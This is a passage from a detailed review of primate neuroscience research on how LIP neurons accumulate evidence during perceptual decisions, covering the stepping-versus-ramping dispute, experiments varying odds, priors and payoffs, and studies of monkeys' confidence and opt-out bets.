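Latimer, Yates and colleagues set off a long dispute in 2015 when they argued, in *Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps during decision-making*, that an LIP neuron's firing rate may jump once on each trial, at an unpredictable moment. The rate would look like a ramp only when averaged across trials.

Averaging over trials can make sudden jumps in firing rate look like a gradual ramp. Suppose a neuron fires at 20 spikes per second and then jumps to 40, and the jump is equally likely to come at any time between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. At 0.3 seconds the rate has jumped on a quarter of trials, so the average is 25. At 0.4 seconds it is 30, and at 0.5 seconds it is 35. The average climbs in a straight line, although the rate never climbs gradually on any trial. If stronger motion makes the jumps come earlier, between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the average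 climbs twice as fast.

The earlier reaction-time recordings had shown that the ramp couldn't come from jumps just before the saccade, because on trials that lasted 0.7 to 1 second, the average firing rate was already rising gradually between 0.2 and 0.5 seconds. But the ramp could still have come from jumps scattered through the whole viewing period.

Variance is a better test, but only among trials that end in the same choice. In the example, half the trials are at 20 and half at 40 after 0.4 seconds, so the rate has a standard deviation of 10. Churchland and colleagues had made a similar comparison with real spikes, using only choices into the response field. They mixed spike counts from the start and end of decisions in whatever proportions reproduced the average ramp. The mixed counts varied more than the recorded ones, so the team rejected stepping for these trials. They couldn't test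 choices to the other target this way because those trials have no common final level to use in the mixture.

When trials with both choices are pooled, variance and correlation cannot be used to distinguish a rate that wanders from one that jumps once. Suppose the rate can jump up or down by the same amount, with the jump equally likely at any moment. The share of trials that have jumped grows linearly with time, so the variance does too, as in diffusion. The correlation between two moments is also the same as in diffusion, √(*i*/*j*).

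Latimer and colleagues fitted a stepping model and a diffusion model to the individual spikes on each trial. The stepping model fit better for about three quarters of the neurons. Shadlen, Kiani and colleagues objected in *Comment on “Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex reveal discrete steps”* (2016) that the result depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence. They included many of the researchers whose earlier recordings had supported accumulation.

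The most damaging objection, from Zylberberg and Shadlen (2016) in *Cause for pause before leaping to conclusions about stepping*, is that Latimer and colleagues' diffusion model had an upper bound but no lower one. When strong motion favoured the other target, the modelled rate drifted down to almost zero and stayed there, whereas real LIP neurons level off at around 10 spikes per second. Every late spike on these trials therefore counted heavily against the diffusion model, while the stepping model could jump to a low rate above zero.

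They checked this with Latimer and colleagues' own code. They simulated 32 sets of spikes from the diffusion model, and the comparison correctly favoured diffusion in 31 of them. When they added a constant 10 spikes per second to the simulated rates, the comparison strongly favoured stepping, even though the spikes still came from diffusion. This makes it hard to put much weight on the original three quarters figure.

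*Discrete Stepping and Nonlinear Ramping Dynamics Underlie Spiking Responses of LIP Neurons*, however, used more realistic models of spiking and again found that stepping described more neurons than simple ramping did. Ramping did about as well as stepping when the researchers gave the ramping model a baseline above zero and a more flexible link between accumulated evidence and firing rate. A single neuron may produce too few spikes in half a second to show whether it steps or ramps.

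### Watching one decision

Recording from many neurons at once avoids this problem. Steinemann and colleagues recorded 1,084 LIP neurons in eight sessions with two monkeys, which made 17,826 decisions. For each moment, they computed a weighted sum of the activity of all the neurons in a session, and they tried several ways of choosing the weights.

One set of weights best produced a straight ramp from the start to the end of each decision. Another came from principal component analysis, which finds the pattern of activity that accounts for the most variance and needs no information about the monkey's choice. The simplest method was to average only the neurons that had the left target in their response fields, which were about 10 to 20% of the total.

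The three methods gave similar results on single trials. The traces wandered up and down rather than ramping, and they gradually spread apart even when the motion strength was the same. Steinemann and colleagues measured this spread over the first 0.3 seconds of accumulation, using 5,927 trials with weak or no coherent motion. The variance grew with time, but more slowly towards the end. They attribute the slowing to the bound and to firing rates being unable to go below zero. After they adjusted for noise from other sources, the correlations between activity at different times were close to those of diffusion.

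These trials included both choices, so a signal that jumped up or down at random times could have given similar variances and correlations. The traces are better evidence because they meander, whereas a stepping signal would be flat before and after its jump. But they show the average activity of a group of neurons, which could drift gradually within one trial even if individual neurons jumped at different moments. Still, any brain area that uses LIP's output presumably pools many neurons, so the pooled signal is what matters for the decision.

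Steinemann and colleagues then asked whether this signal is the decision variable. If it is, it should predict the choice and the reaction time even among trials with the same motion, and predict them better as time passes. A later value should also make an earlier one largely redundant, since a running total already includes the earlier evidence.

They tested this with signals from the first 0.55 seconds of trials that lasted at least 0.67 seconds, so no decision had yet ended in a saccade. When the signal was higher, the monkey was more likely to choose left and made leftward choices sooner. Both relationships grew stronger over time. Once the analysis included the signal at 0.55 seconds, earlier values added much less. This reduction was statistically significant in 47 of 48 comparisons, but the earlier values didn't become completely redundant. This is expected when the electrodes record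 only a small sample of the relevant neurons, and simulations with noisy neurons gave similar results.

They also trained a decoder, a statistical program that makes predictions from neurons' firing, to tell whether the monkey would look left within the next 150 milliseconds. Although it learned only from trials that ended in a left choice, it predicted whether the monkey would look left or right almost as well as a decoder trained on the choices themselves. Much the same signal in LIP seems to determine both what the monkey chooses and when.

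The probes also recorded neurons that earlier experimenters would have passed over, including 77 whose response fields covered the dots and whose firing depended on the direction of motion, as it does in MT. These neurons responded to direction about 0.1 seconds earlier than the neurons with a target in their fields. Their activity was weakly linked to the choice, and the link did not grow with time. When their firing favored leftward motion more than usual, the left-target neurons tended to fire more a little later. So LIP may contain both the momentary evidence and its running total, and may do the adding itself. These are only correlations, and nobody can yet test the idea by switching off just the direction-sensitive neurons.

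### Is the total tied to the eye movement?

The monkeys in these experiments spend the whole decision preparing to look at one of two places. A gradual shift of attention towards the chosen target could produce much the same ramp as a gradual build-up of evidence, even if the monkey had already decided.

*A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* tested whether LIP neurons accumulate evidence by making the task urgent. Two monkeys had to start planning a saccade before they knew which way the dots were moving, and then answer before a deadline. If LIP neurons accumulate the evidence, their activity should separate the two choices on these fast trials too, and separate them more when the evidence is stronger. Instead, with stronger evidence, the monkeys became more accurate but the separation in LIP became weaker. This is a serious problem for the idea that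 every decision about motion has to go through an accumulator in LIP. The result is less informative about slow decisions, where the monkey has time to accumulate evidence. Experiments in which researchers silenced LIP provide more direct evidence about those decisions.

Other experiments suggest that the accumulated evidence isn't tied to one eye movement. In *Decision formation in parietal cortex transcends a fixed frame of reference*, two monkeys saw the dots but had to look at another target, and then back at the centre, before reporting the direction. Each shift of gaze moves a neuron's response field to a different part of the screen, so a neuron tracking the evidence for one target may no longer have that target in its field. Recordings from 832 neurons showed that the information passed to other neurons, whose fields now covered the target, and the decision process continued.

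*Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* separated when the monkey decided from what it decided. The monkey first looked at a blue target to stop the dots, which showed only that it had finished deciding. Later it looked at one of two red targets to report the direction. The researchers recorded 3,566 LIP neurons in two monkeys and, as the title indicates, found separate but coordinated representations. The single signal that Steinemann and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their task, in which one saccade reports both the direction and that the monkey has finished deciding.

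As in LIP, neurons in the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, which both help produce saccades, predict a monkey's choice in the motion task. Steinemann and colleagues recorded from the colliculus and LIP in the same sessions, and their group concluded that bursts of activity in the colliculus end accumulation in LIP.

Rodent experiments have extended the search to much more of the brain. Khilkevich and colleagues reported in 2024 that small groups of neurons in most recorded areas integrated visual evidence as mice watched for a change in the speed of a moving pattern, but only after the mice had learned the task. Bondy and colleagues recorded from many regions at once in rats comparing clicks on the left and right, and found that choice-related signals in several regions fluctuated together. If so many areas carry some version of the accumulated evidence, ramping activity in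 one of them is a weak sign that the decision is made there.

Studies of how these signals change over time have also made the distinction between ramps and steps look less sharp. In 2025, Luo and colleagues, again using rats and clicks, found that incoming sounds drive the activity at first, and that the network's own dynamics then take over quite suddenly. Clicks after this moment had little influence on the choice. Such a switch can make some neurons appear to ramp and others appear to step. In the premotor cortex of monkeys, Genkin and colleagues found that neurons with very different firing patterns all followed one shared variable, whose behaviour resembled that of an attractor network.

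### A running total, but of what?

Recordings from monkeys are good reason to think that groups of LIP neurons carry something very like summed evidence, at least when the monkey has time to deliberate. It is much less clear that the sum represents a probability.

The firing rate of the winning neurons can't represent the probability that the choice is correct. Just before the saccade, the rate is about the same at 51.2% coherence, where choices are almost always right, as at 3.2%, where they are often wrong. Urgency also raises firing as time passes, so a neuron that reaches the usual final rate late in a trial has received less evidence than one that reaches it early. A later stage that estimated the chance of being right would have to correct for urgency or draw on the losing neurons as well.

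Measurements of variance and correlation are the strongest evidence for accumulation, but they don't distinguish a network that represents probabilities from one that only adds up evidence. Churchland and colleagues simulated a network designed to represent a probability for every possible direction of motion, and its variance and correlations had the same pattern as ordinary diffusion.

Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026), in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, trained artificial neural networks to judge moving dots from the pixels on a screen. The networks received 1 point for a correct answer, nothing for a wrong one, and a 0.1-point penalty for answering too early or too late. They were not explicitly trained to accumulate evidence, but about 73% of the units in the layer with memory learned to do so, and their activity rose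 faster when the motion was stronger. Networks without that layer relied on single extreme samples, and networks trained only on noiseless motion did no better than one sample would allow.

The training method gave each network a separate output that estimates future reward. When only correct answers earn points, that estimate should rise with the chance of being right. But the researchers built this output into the network, and recordings of the ramping units would look the same whether or not anything used them to estimate a probability. Similarly, a monkey that earns juice only for correct choices has to know which option has more accumulated evidence and when to stop, and it can do that without knowing how likely it is to be right.

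## Recordings when the odds, the priors and the payoffs are varied

How much a tenth of a second of weak dot motion should sway a monkey's choice depends on the noise in its neurons, which experimenters can only estimate. In *Probabilistic reasoning by neurons* (2007), Yang and Shadlen replaced the moving dots with simple shapes so that they could set the odds exactly and check whether the activity of LIP neurons tracked them.

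### Shapes with known odds

Two monkeys learned to choose between a red and a green target after seeing four shapes. The shapes appeared one by one, half a second apart, and stayed on the screen until the end of the sequence. The computer drew each one at random from a set of ten, and every shape in the set had a fixed weight. Four favoured red, with weights of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and four favoured green, with weights of −0.3, −0.5, −0.7 and −0.9. The other two were "trumps" with infinite weight, one for red and one for green. If *W* is the sum of the four weights on a trial, then

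probability that red pays = 10^*W* / (1 + 10^*W*).

If the four shapes have weights of 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 and −0.7, their sum, *W*, is 0.4. *W* is the base-10 logarithm of the odds that red will be rewarded, so those odds are 10^0.4, or about 2.51 to 1, and the probability is 2.51/3.51, or about 0.72. Red is the better choice, but a monkey that chooses it will get no juice on more than a quarter of such trials. Statisticians call one unit of *W* a ban, which corresponds to odds of 10 to 1.

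The ten shapes can make 715 different combinations of four, so memorising them was not a practical strategy. After about 130,000 trials of practice each on the full task, one monkey picked the better target more than 85% of the time and the other about 75%. Yang and Shadlen worked out from the choices how much each shape swayed each monkey. These subjective weights were in roughly the right order but not exactly right for either monkey, though the more accurate monkey's were closer. Even that monkey never seems to have learned that a trump shape determines which target is better.

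While the monkeys watched the shapes, the experimenters recorded from 64 LIP neurons, with one target in each neuron's response field. Firing began to change 150 to 200 milliseconds after a new shape appeared, and the change lasted. From the second shape onwards, the average neuron fired about 2.5 spikes per second faster for every ban of evidence in favour of its target. This effect is small, as the 0.4 ban in the example would raise the rate by just one spike per second.

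The neurons responded to the evidence the shapes gave for or against a target, not to how the shapes looked. The red target was in the response field on some trials and the green one on others, so the same shapes could favour the neuron's target or count against it, and the firing changed accordingly. The firing also varied with the evidence among trials that ended in the same choice, so it didn't just reflect the coming eye movement. Of the neurons whose firing varied with the evidence, 84% still showed the effect after the first shape once the analysis allowed for the choice, but only 28% did after the fourth, when the monkey had presumably made up its mind. A variance test like the one used against stepping also ruled out the idea that the monkey favoured one target after each shape and sometimes switched.

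Exactly which quantity the neurons followed is less clear. A shape is worth its full weight as evidence only when it comes last. A shape with a weight of 0.9 is worth only about 0.3 ban, or odds of about 2 to 1, when it comes first, because the three shapes still to come may outweigh it. An ideal observer would allow for this, but a monkey could instead learn a single value for each shape from how often the red target was rewarded on trials that included that shape. Yang and Shadlen concede that this simpler quantity would have produced similar results.

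The subjective weights would too. Firing was easier to predict from the true log odds and the subjective weights together than from the true log odds alone. We would expect this if LIP activity reflects the monkey's own opinion of the evidence, including its mistakes. A credence is also an opinion of the evidence that can differ from the true odds.

In this task, a target that is more likely to be rewarded is also worth more, so the firing could also have reflected how much juice the monkey expected. But firing rose in roughly a straight line with the log odds, which gives some reason to doubt this. Going from 0 to 1 ban raises the probability of a reward by 41 percentage points, from 50% to 91%, but going from 1 to 2 bans raises it by only 8. If firing were proportional to probability or to expected juice, it should therefore level off as the evidence becomes strong. However, Yang and Shadlen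 did not vary the size of the reward, and they don't rule out that LIP encodes value in some form.

### Letting the monkey stop

The shapes stayed on the screen, so the monkeys could have waited for all four and judged them together. Kira, Yang and Shadlen (2015) ruled this out in *A Neural Implementation of Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test* by showing each shape for only a quarter of a second and presenting new ones until the monkey looked at a target.

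They also changed how the computer picked the shapes. It first chose which target would be rewarded, then drew the shapes, with those that favored that target more likely to appear. A shape with a weight of 0.5 was 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times as likely to appear when the target it favored was the rewarded one as when the other target was. Each shape was therefore an independent piece of evidence with a fixed weight, and the log odds were exactly the running sum of the weights.

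A given total here always means the same probability of being right, unlike in a session that mixes easy and hard dots. A monkey that stopped at exactly 1 ban would be right 91% of the time, whether it had seen two shapes or ten.

One monkey used 5.7 shapes on average and was right 85% of the time, while the other used 2.4 and was right 80% of the time. With only one shape, they could have been right at most 63% of the time. The average evidence at the moment of choice was similar after short and long sequences, which suggests that the monkeys stopped when the total was high enough. However, the evidence at that moment varied a good deal from trial to trial.

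In recordings from 67 LIP neurons, firing rose and fell noisily with the running sum of the evidence. The average rate converged on about 50 spikes per second before the monkey chose the target in the response field, whether the choice was correct or wrong. Kira and colleagues infer that the decision ends when the firing reaches a bound, and that errors happen when the firing misrepresents the evidence. As in the dots task, the average final rate doesn't show which choices are wrong. For that task, however, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025), in *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, found clues in the differences between neurons.

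The monkeys earned rewards at 86% and 92% of the best possible rate. Misjudging the shapes explains little of the shortfall, since a noiseless observer that gave the shapes the same weights as the monkeys did would have lost only about 1%. Noise in the running total of evidence seems to explain more of it. One monkey also showed urgency in its LIP firing, and its slower choices were less accurate.

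In the other monkey, LIP neurons followed the evidence when the red target was in the response field, but when the green target was there, they didn't follow it until just before the eye movement. Yet the monkey did the task equally well. It may have treated every trial as a decision for or against red, or it may have relied on another part of the brain for green. Either way, an animal can combine probabilistic evidence well without a running total in LIP for each option.

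### When one direction is more common

A decision should depend on the prior odds as well as the evidence. If the dots move right on 80% of trials, the odds of "right" are 4 to 1 before any dots appear. Bayes' rule adds the log of these odds to the log odds from the evidence. In a drift-diffusion model with a known difficulty, this means the total starts closer to the bound for "right" and nothing else changes.

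A fixed head start is the wrong way to account for prior odds when the difficulty is unknown. In the earlier example, drifts of 0.5 and 2 are equally likely. If the total is 1 in favour of left after half a second, the evidence alone makes left 6.9 times as likely as right. Prior odds of 4 to 1 for right reduce this to about 1.7 to 1, so left is still the better choice. If the total is the same after two seconds, the evidence makes left only 3 times as likely, and the prior odds make right the better choice.

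The prior is as strong after two seconds as after half a second, but the evidence counts for less. If the brain combines the two by adding a bias to the accumulated evidence, the bias has to grow over time, in this example from about 0.73 after half a second to about 1.25 after two seconds.

Hanks, Mazurek and colleagues (2011), in *Elapsed Decision Time Affects the Weighting of Prior Probability*, tested this idea with two people and four monkeys. In some blocks of trials both directions were equally common, and in others one direction came up 80% of the time. The experimenters told the people which type each block was. They began each of the monkeys' uneven blocks with 20 trials of 100% coherence in the common direction, but the monkeys still needed 200 to 300 trials to adjust fully.

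Their model measures the bias against the height of the bound:

bias = bound height × (log odds of the prior) / (log odds of being right at that time).

Blocks in which both directions were equally likely show how often choices made at each moment are right. If choices at some moment are right 90% of the time, an 80% prior is worth 63% of the distance to the bound. If later choices are right only 85% of the time, the same prior is worth 80% of the distance. This model explained the choices and reaction times of every person and of the monkeys much better than a fixed head start did, even when Hanks and colleagues let the bounds close in over time. The subjects underused the prior, with people behaving as if the common direction came up about 70% of the time and monkeys as if it came up about 64%.

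A better test was to ask the two people to answer faster. Hasty choices rest on less evidence, so the prior should influence them more. When the two people responded carefully, the prior biased their choices as much as an extra 5.1% and 4.1% coherence would have. When they hurried, this rose to 10.8% and 8.3%. The model accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the hurried choices and reaction times in the uneven blocks, although Hanks and colleagues had set its parameters without using any of those trials.

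These figures also count against a simpler explanation, in which the brain adds a constant push towards the common direction and the bias grows over time without the brain tracking how reliable the evidence is. A constant push would be equivalent to the same amount of extra motion however fast the person was working, but in Hanks and colleagues' experiment the equivalent amount doubled. Diaz, Pisauro and colleagues (2024), in *Prior probability biases perceptual choices by modulating the accumulation rate*, combined scalp recordings of electrical activity with a drift-diffusion model and concluded that expectations change the rate of accumulation, not its starting level, which would fit either explanation.

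Hanks and colleagues then looked for the growing bias in 52 LIP neurons from two of the monkeys. Just before the dots appeared, neurons already fired slightly faster, by 4.6 spikes per second, when the prior favoured the target in their response field than when it favoured the other one. During the motion, firing also climbed faster when the prior favoured the neuron's target and more slowly when it didn't, mainly when the motion was weak. At 0% coherence, where decisions take longest, the prior's effect on the rate of climb increased as the trial went on, so the bias accelerated.

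The recordings show that the prior and the evidence affect the same neurons, and that their relative influence changes over time roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes. The monkeys could have learned from feedback when to favour the more common answer, without working through the rule itself.

### When one direction pays more

Payoffs should bias choices much as priors do. Suppose a correct "right" earns two drops of juice and a correct "left" earns one. If *p* is the probability that the dots are moving right, a monkey should choose right when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3. It should make the same choices if both answers earn the same reward but rightward motion is twice as common. An experimenter who sees only the choices can't tell whether the monkey thinks "right" is more likely or expects a larger reward for it.

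Rorie, Gao and colleagues (2010), in *Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making*, recorded from 82 LIP neurons in two monkeys while varying the payoffs. Before the dots appeared, the two targets turned both red, both blue, or one of each. Correctly choosing a red target earned twice as much juice as correctly choosing a blue one. The dots then moved for half a second, and the monkey answered after a short delay.

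When the rewards were unequal, both monkeys biased their choices towards the larger one by nearly the right amount. They collected about 98% of the juice they could have got, given how well they could see the motion. Doubling both rewards did not change their choices.

The neurons fired faster when both rewards were large than when both were small, and some of this difference lasted until the end of the trial, even though the overall size of the rewards was irrelevant to the choice. They also fired faster when their own target was worth more than the other one. This effect was strongest around the start of the motion and faded as firing came to depend more on the evidence and the coming choice. A neuron's firing rate at any given moment therefore can't be read as a probability without knowing the rewards at stake.

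A later stage could remove some of the ambiguity by subtracting the activity of one target's neurons from that of the other's. This cancels whatever is common to both, including the effect of doubling both rewards, but not the effect of unequal rewards. That is fine for choosing a target, since the option with the larger reward should have an advantage. But a monkey that used the same difference to judge its chance of being right would be too confident when it chose the target with the larger reward.

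When rewards were unequal, firing for the target with the larger reward started at a higher level, but over the first 200 milliseconds of accumulation it climbed at the same rate as firing for the target with the smaller one. This seems inconsistent with the growing bias that Hanks and colleagues found, because payoffs and priors should have equivalent effects. The difference may come from the task. Rorie and colleagues always showed the dots for half a second, so a monkey that used the whole display would always weigh the evidence at the same moment and would need only one fixed bias. That might also be why the monkeys lost so little juice.

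The researchers had more trouble explaining why accuracy stayed the same when both rewards were large. Larger rewards raised the starting level for both targets, which should have brought both totals closer to their bounds and made the decisions hastier. They could reproduce one monkey's results with a model in which most of the noise is constant within a trial and varies between trials, so that accumulating for longer improves accuracy only a little. This is hard to reconcile with Churchland and colleagues' finding that the variance in LIP grows linearly, as it does when new noise keeps accumulating. Rorie and colleagues also allow that there may be no bound in this task, and that the monkey may simply compare the two totals when it has to answer.

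### Being right and being rewarded

Other researchers have looked for separate signals of probability and value outside LIP, in the frontal eye field and in the caudate nucleus, part of the basal ganglia deep in the brain. They used the reaction-time dots task, again with a larger reward for one direction. *The caudate nucleus contributes causally to decisions that balance reward*, a study of 142 caudate neurons in two monkeys, found that many of them were sensitive both to the motion and to which answer paid more. Fan, Gold and Ding (2020) compared the two areas in *Frontal eye field and caudate neurons make different contributions*. Neurons in both areas responded to the task in similar ways. But in the frontal eye field, unlike the caudate, the neurons that predicted the choice also reflected the bias in accumulation that the researchers had inferred from the monkeys' behaviour.

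Unequal rewards also let researchers test whether neurons encode confidence or expected juice after the choice. A monkey that is 90% likely to be right about a one-drop answer can expect 0.9 drops on average. If it is 60% likely to be right about a two-drop answer, it can expect 1.2 drops. It should be more confident in the first choice but expect more juice from the second. When the rewards are equal, confidence and expected juice always rise and fall together, so a neuron that seems to encode confidence may only encode expected juice.

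*Neural Representations of Post-Decision Accuracy and Reward Expectation* (2024) used this design to separate accuracy from expected reward, at least partially. Individual neurons in both areas carried distinguishable signals of each, though the signals had different time courses in the two areas and were spread differently across the neurons.

A brain area could mix probability and value in every neuron and still keep them separable, as betting accounts of belief require, provided that the proportions differ from neuron to neuron and a later stage combines them correctly. For example, if one neuron's firing is proportional to twice the accuracy signal plus the reward signal, and another's to the accuracy signal plus twice the reward signal, then doubling the first and subtracting the second leaves three times the accuracy signal and none of the reward signal.

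Some evidence suggests that the monkeys used both signals. Occasionally but consistently, they adjusted later decisions according to how accurate their earlier ones were likely to have been and how much reward they had expected. These adjustments were reliably related to the activity of caudate neurons but not of frontal eye field neurons. So although both signals are present in the frontal eye field, there is no evidence yet that monkeys use them there to adjust their next decision.

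## Recordings while monkeys bet on their own choices

The monkeys in the experiments on odds, priors and payoffs could pick a target but had no way to report how sure they were. In a 2009 experiment, Kiani and Shadlen offered two monkeys a guaranteed reward that they could take instead of judging the dots. They recorded from LIP to see whether firing during the decision predicted when the monkeys would take it.

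### Taking the sure reward

The dots moved for 0.1 to 0.9 seconds, and the monkey then had to wait more than a second before answering. On a random half of trials, a third target appeared partway through the wait. Looking at it always earned juice, on average 79% as much as a correct choice. A wrong choice earned nothing and brought a short time-out. The experimenters adjusted the size of the sure reward so that the monkeys took it nearly half the time, which left plenty of trials of each kind to compare.

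Both monkeys opted out more often when the motion was weaker or briefer. They could have done this without judging their own decisions, by learning that weak or brief motion led to a reward less often. But at almost every motion strength and duration, they were right more often when they turned down the sure reward than when it wasn't offered, which is better evidence that they were judging their decisions.

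Suppose that after half a second of weak motion, the total evidence averages 0.25 across trials, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A monkey that chooses by the sign of the total will be right 64% of the time. If it recognises weak motion and opts out of half of these trials at random, it will still be right on 64% of the rest. But if it opts out whenever the total is within 0.5 of zero, which is also about half the time, it will be right on 71% of the rest. Opting out can improve accuracy at a given motion strength only if the animal uses something about the individual trial.

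The improvement also appeared when Kiani and Shadlen repeated identical sequences of dots, so the monkeys' bets depended partly on variation inside their own brains.

For each of 70 LIP neurons, the experimenters put one direction target in the neuron's response field, the other on the opposite side of the screen and the sure target off to one side. They looked at the firing in the last 0.2 seconds before the sure target appeared, when the monkey couldn't yet know whether that target would be offered. When the monkey went on to choose the sure target, the neurons had fired less than before a choice of the target in their response field and more than before a choice of the opposite target. Each difference was about a fifth of the firing rate just before the motion began.

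Each of these neurons fires fastest when the monkey is confident in the target in the neuron's response field and slowest when it is confident in the other target. When confidence is low, the rate is near the middle. The firing rate of one neuron alone therefore isn't a measure of confidence.

An intermediate average firing rate can come from mixing trials with high rates and trials with low rates, as the dispute over ramps and steps showed. Opt-out trials would be such a mixture if the monkey always committed fully to one direction and then sometimes opted out anyway. The rate would then vary more between trials than if it were intermediate on each one. Kiani and Shadlen found that the variance on opt-out trials was significantly smaller than such a mixture would produce, so the rate was intermediate on at least many of these trials. This is also evidence against a network that settles completely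 into one of two states before the sure target appears.

Single neurons weakly predicted the monkey's bets on individual trials. The monkey opted out a few percentage points less often when a neuron's firing rate was further from its average. A small effect is expected, since many neurons presumably influence each decision. The relationship remained after Kiani and Shadlen controlled for the strength and duration of the motion, and it held when the dots were identical. So chance fluctuations in LIP that make a choice more or less clear-cut are also correlated with whether the monkey bets on it.

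How quickly firing built up during the motion also predicted the bet, and added information beyond the firing level just before the sure target appeared. In reaction-time tasks, a faster build-up means an earlier decision, so Kiani and Shadlen see this as a sign that decision time contributes to confidence.

### Three parameters and a prediction

Kiani and Shadlen explained the bets with a drift-diffusion model that has three parameters. One converts motion strength into drift, another sets the height of the bounds, and the third is a criterion for betting. The accumulated evidence stops changing when it reaches a bound or when the dots disappear. The model then computes the log odds of being right from the accumulated evidence and the elapsed time, allowing for the mix of easy and hard trials, and opts out if the log odds are below the criterion.

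A single accumulator is enough here because the experimenter decides when the motion ends. After 0.2 seconds of weak motion, the total has often not reached either bound, so its distance from zero varies and is informative. This also explains how the average firing of LIP neurons could predict the bets in this experiment even though it reaches a common level before every choice in the reaction-time task.

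They set the three parameters using only the monkeys' accuracy when there was no sure target and how often they chose the sure target when there was one. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy after they declined the sure target, and it accounted for 95% of the variation in that accuracy across motion strengths and durations. This is a demanding test for such a simple model, but other rules could do well too. For example, a monkey that opts out whenever the total is small compared with its noise would also become more accurate on the remaining trials, without calculating any odds.

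The fitted criterion was a log odds of about 0.59, or a 64% chance of being right if the logarithm is natural. A monkey that valued juice by volume should have taken the sure reward whenever its chance of being right was below 79%, and the time-out after errors should have made it even more cautious. The monkeys therefore seem to have gambled on quite a few choices where the sure reward would have given them more juice on average. They may have overestimated their chances or cared less about the sure reward than its volume suggests, but we can't determine which from their bets alone.

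### Attention and expected reward

When the dots had been moving away from a neuron's target, the neuron fired more before the monkey opted out than before it chose the opposite target. This is evidence against an explanation based on attention. LIP neurons also respond to where an animal directs its attention, and the sure target always appeared in the same place within an experiment, so an unsure monkey might have shifted its attention there in advance. That shift should have made neurons for both direction targets fire less before the monkey opted out.

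Kiani and Shadlen also recorded 19 neurons whose response fields covered the sure target's location. If the monkeys had been preparing for the sure target, these neurons should have become more active before it appeared. Their activity was low, didn't change significantly during the motion or the wait that followed, and didn't predict the bet. So the monkeys don't seem to have treated the task as a choice among three targets from the start.

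Once the sure target appeared, the firing of these neurons began to predict the bet. Their response in the first 0.2 seconds was about 8% larger if the monkey was going to take the sure reward, and the difference then grew. The firing of the neurons for the direction targets dipped, recovered, and then gradually fell to the level that normally precedes a choice of the opposite target. By then the firing mostly reflected where the monkey was about to look, so the evidence about confidence must come from the earlier period.

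Expected reward is harder to rule out. A target is worth more to the monkey when it is more likely to be correct, so neurons that represent the value of the target in their response field should also fire at an intermediate rate when the monkey is unsure. Kiani and Shadlen reply that stronger motion makes a choice more likely to earn juice, yet when the monkeys declined the sure reward, motion strength had very little effect on the firing just before the offer. This is a good argument against a signal that follows the average reward at each motion strength, but not against one that follows the reward the monkey itself expects on that trial. Kiani and Shadlen accept that this subjective expectation is equivalent to certainty in their task. They answer that the activity arises from the process that forms the decision, which an account based on value doesn't explain. But an experiment in which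 every correct choice earns the same reward can't separate certainty from expected reward.

### Choosing and betting with one eye movement

In the sure-bet task, the sure bet is offered after the motion ends, so the experiment can't show whether the monkey was assessing its confidence while still deciding. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch could test this with their four-target task, because the monkey reports its choice and its bet together as soon as it is ready.

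Over 216 sessions and 202,689 trials, the monkeys were more accurate when they bet high, even when the dots were identical up to the moment of the eye movement. They also decided faster on high-bet trials, except when the motion was strongest. At a given motion strength, they bet high less often after longer decisions. Similarly, people report less confidence after longer decisions in the version with coloured bars.

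Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch used chance variation in the dots to find out when the motion influenced the choice and when it influenced the bet. They measured how much rightward or leftward motion each frame actually contained and averaged this separately for each kind of response. The averages for "right" and "left" choices separated about 0.1 seconds after the motion began and stayed apart until about 0.1 seconds before the eye moved. Extra motion in the chosen direction made a high bet more likely both early and late in the trial. If the monkeys had always chosen a direction before assessing their confidence, early motion should have affected the choice and later motion the bet. The overlap makes a fixed order unlikely, although averaging could hide an order that varied from trial to trial.

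The monkeys also changed their minds on a small number of trials, looking at one target and then quickly at another. They revised the direction, the bet or both. Changes from the wrong direction to the correct one were more common when the motion was strong, as we would expect if evidence was still arriving when the eyes first moved.

Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch then fitted two models to the behaviour. In the serial model, a single accumulator reaches a bound for left or right, and further evidence moves it to another bound that determines whether the bet is high or low. The reaction time includes both stages. The parallel model is a race model in which the bet depends on the losing accumulator's total and the elapsed time.

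The parallel model fitted both monkeys better. One monkey took much longer to make low bets than high ones, and the serial model couldn't produce a difference that large. It matched the other monkey's reaction times more closely, but this made its fit to that monkey's choices somewhat worse.

The clearest difference was on error trials. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch fitted the betting part of each model to correct trials and used it to predict the bets on errors. The serial model predicted fewer high bets on errors as the motion got stronger, as expected when late evidence can expose a mistake. The monkeys instead bet high more often on errors when the motion was stronger.

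This is good evidence against a strictly serial process in this task. Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch did not test a mixed model, in which the two judgements develop together and a further stage of accumulation refines the bet. They expect that such a model would also predict falling confidence in errors if the extra stage lasted long enough, so a short extra stage remains possible. They don't claim that confidence always develops alongside the choice, and they accept that evidence after the choice matters in many other tasks. In The Transmitter's *Is confidence a second thought—or part of the first one?* (2026), Zylberberg likewise suggests that neural circuits may calculate confidence along with the choice in some contexts.

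### When the bet appears in LIP

The 407 LIP neurons in the study typically had one of the two left-hand targets in their response fields, either the high bet or the low one. A neuron involved in a serial process should first distinguish left from right and only later high from low. In the averages for both groups of neurons, the two distinctions emerged at about the same time. Firing before a choice of the neuron's own target diverged from firing before a choice of the other left-hand target about as early as it diverged from firing before a choice of the right-hand targets.

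Both groups of neurons also passed Churchland and colleagues' tests of variance and correlation for accumulated noise. This helped exclude another serial process, in which the monkey first decides between, say, the two high-bet targets and then between the two low-bet targets. Neurons for the low-bet targets would then start accumulating evidence only after a delay that varied between trials. When Vivar-Lazo and Fetsch simulated this delay, it produced correlations that didn't match those of either group.

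They then trained two decoders for each session, one to predict the direction and one to predict the bet, from an average of 14 neurons recorded together. Both decoders began to do better than chance about 0.2 seconds after the motion started, while the monkey was still watching the dots. The direction decoder was most accurate just before the eye movement, and the bet decoder about 0.1 seconds after it. The bet decoder's late peak could reflect further evaluation of the evidence, or the monkey's expectation of a reward or a penalty.

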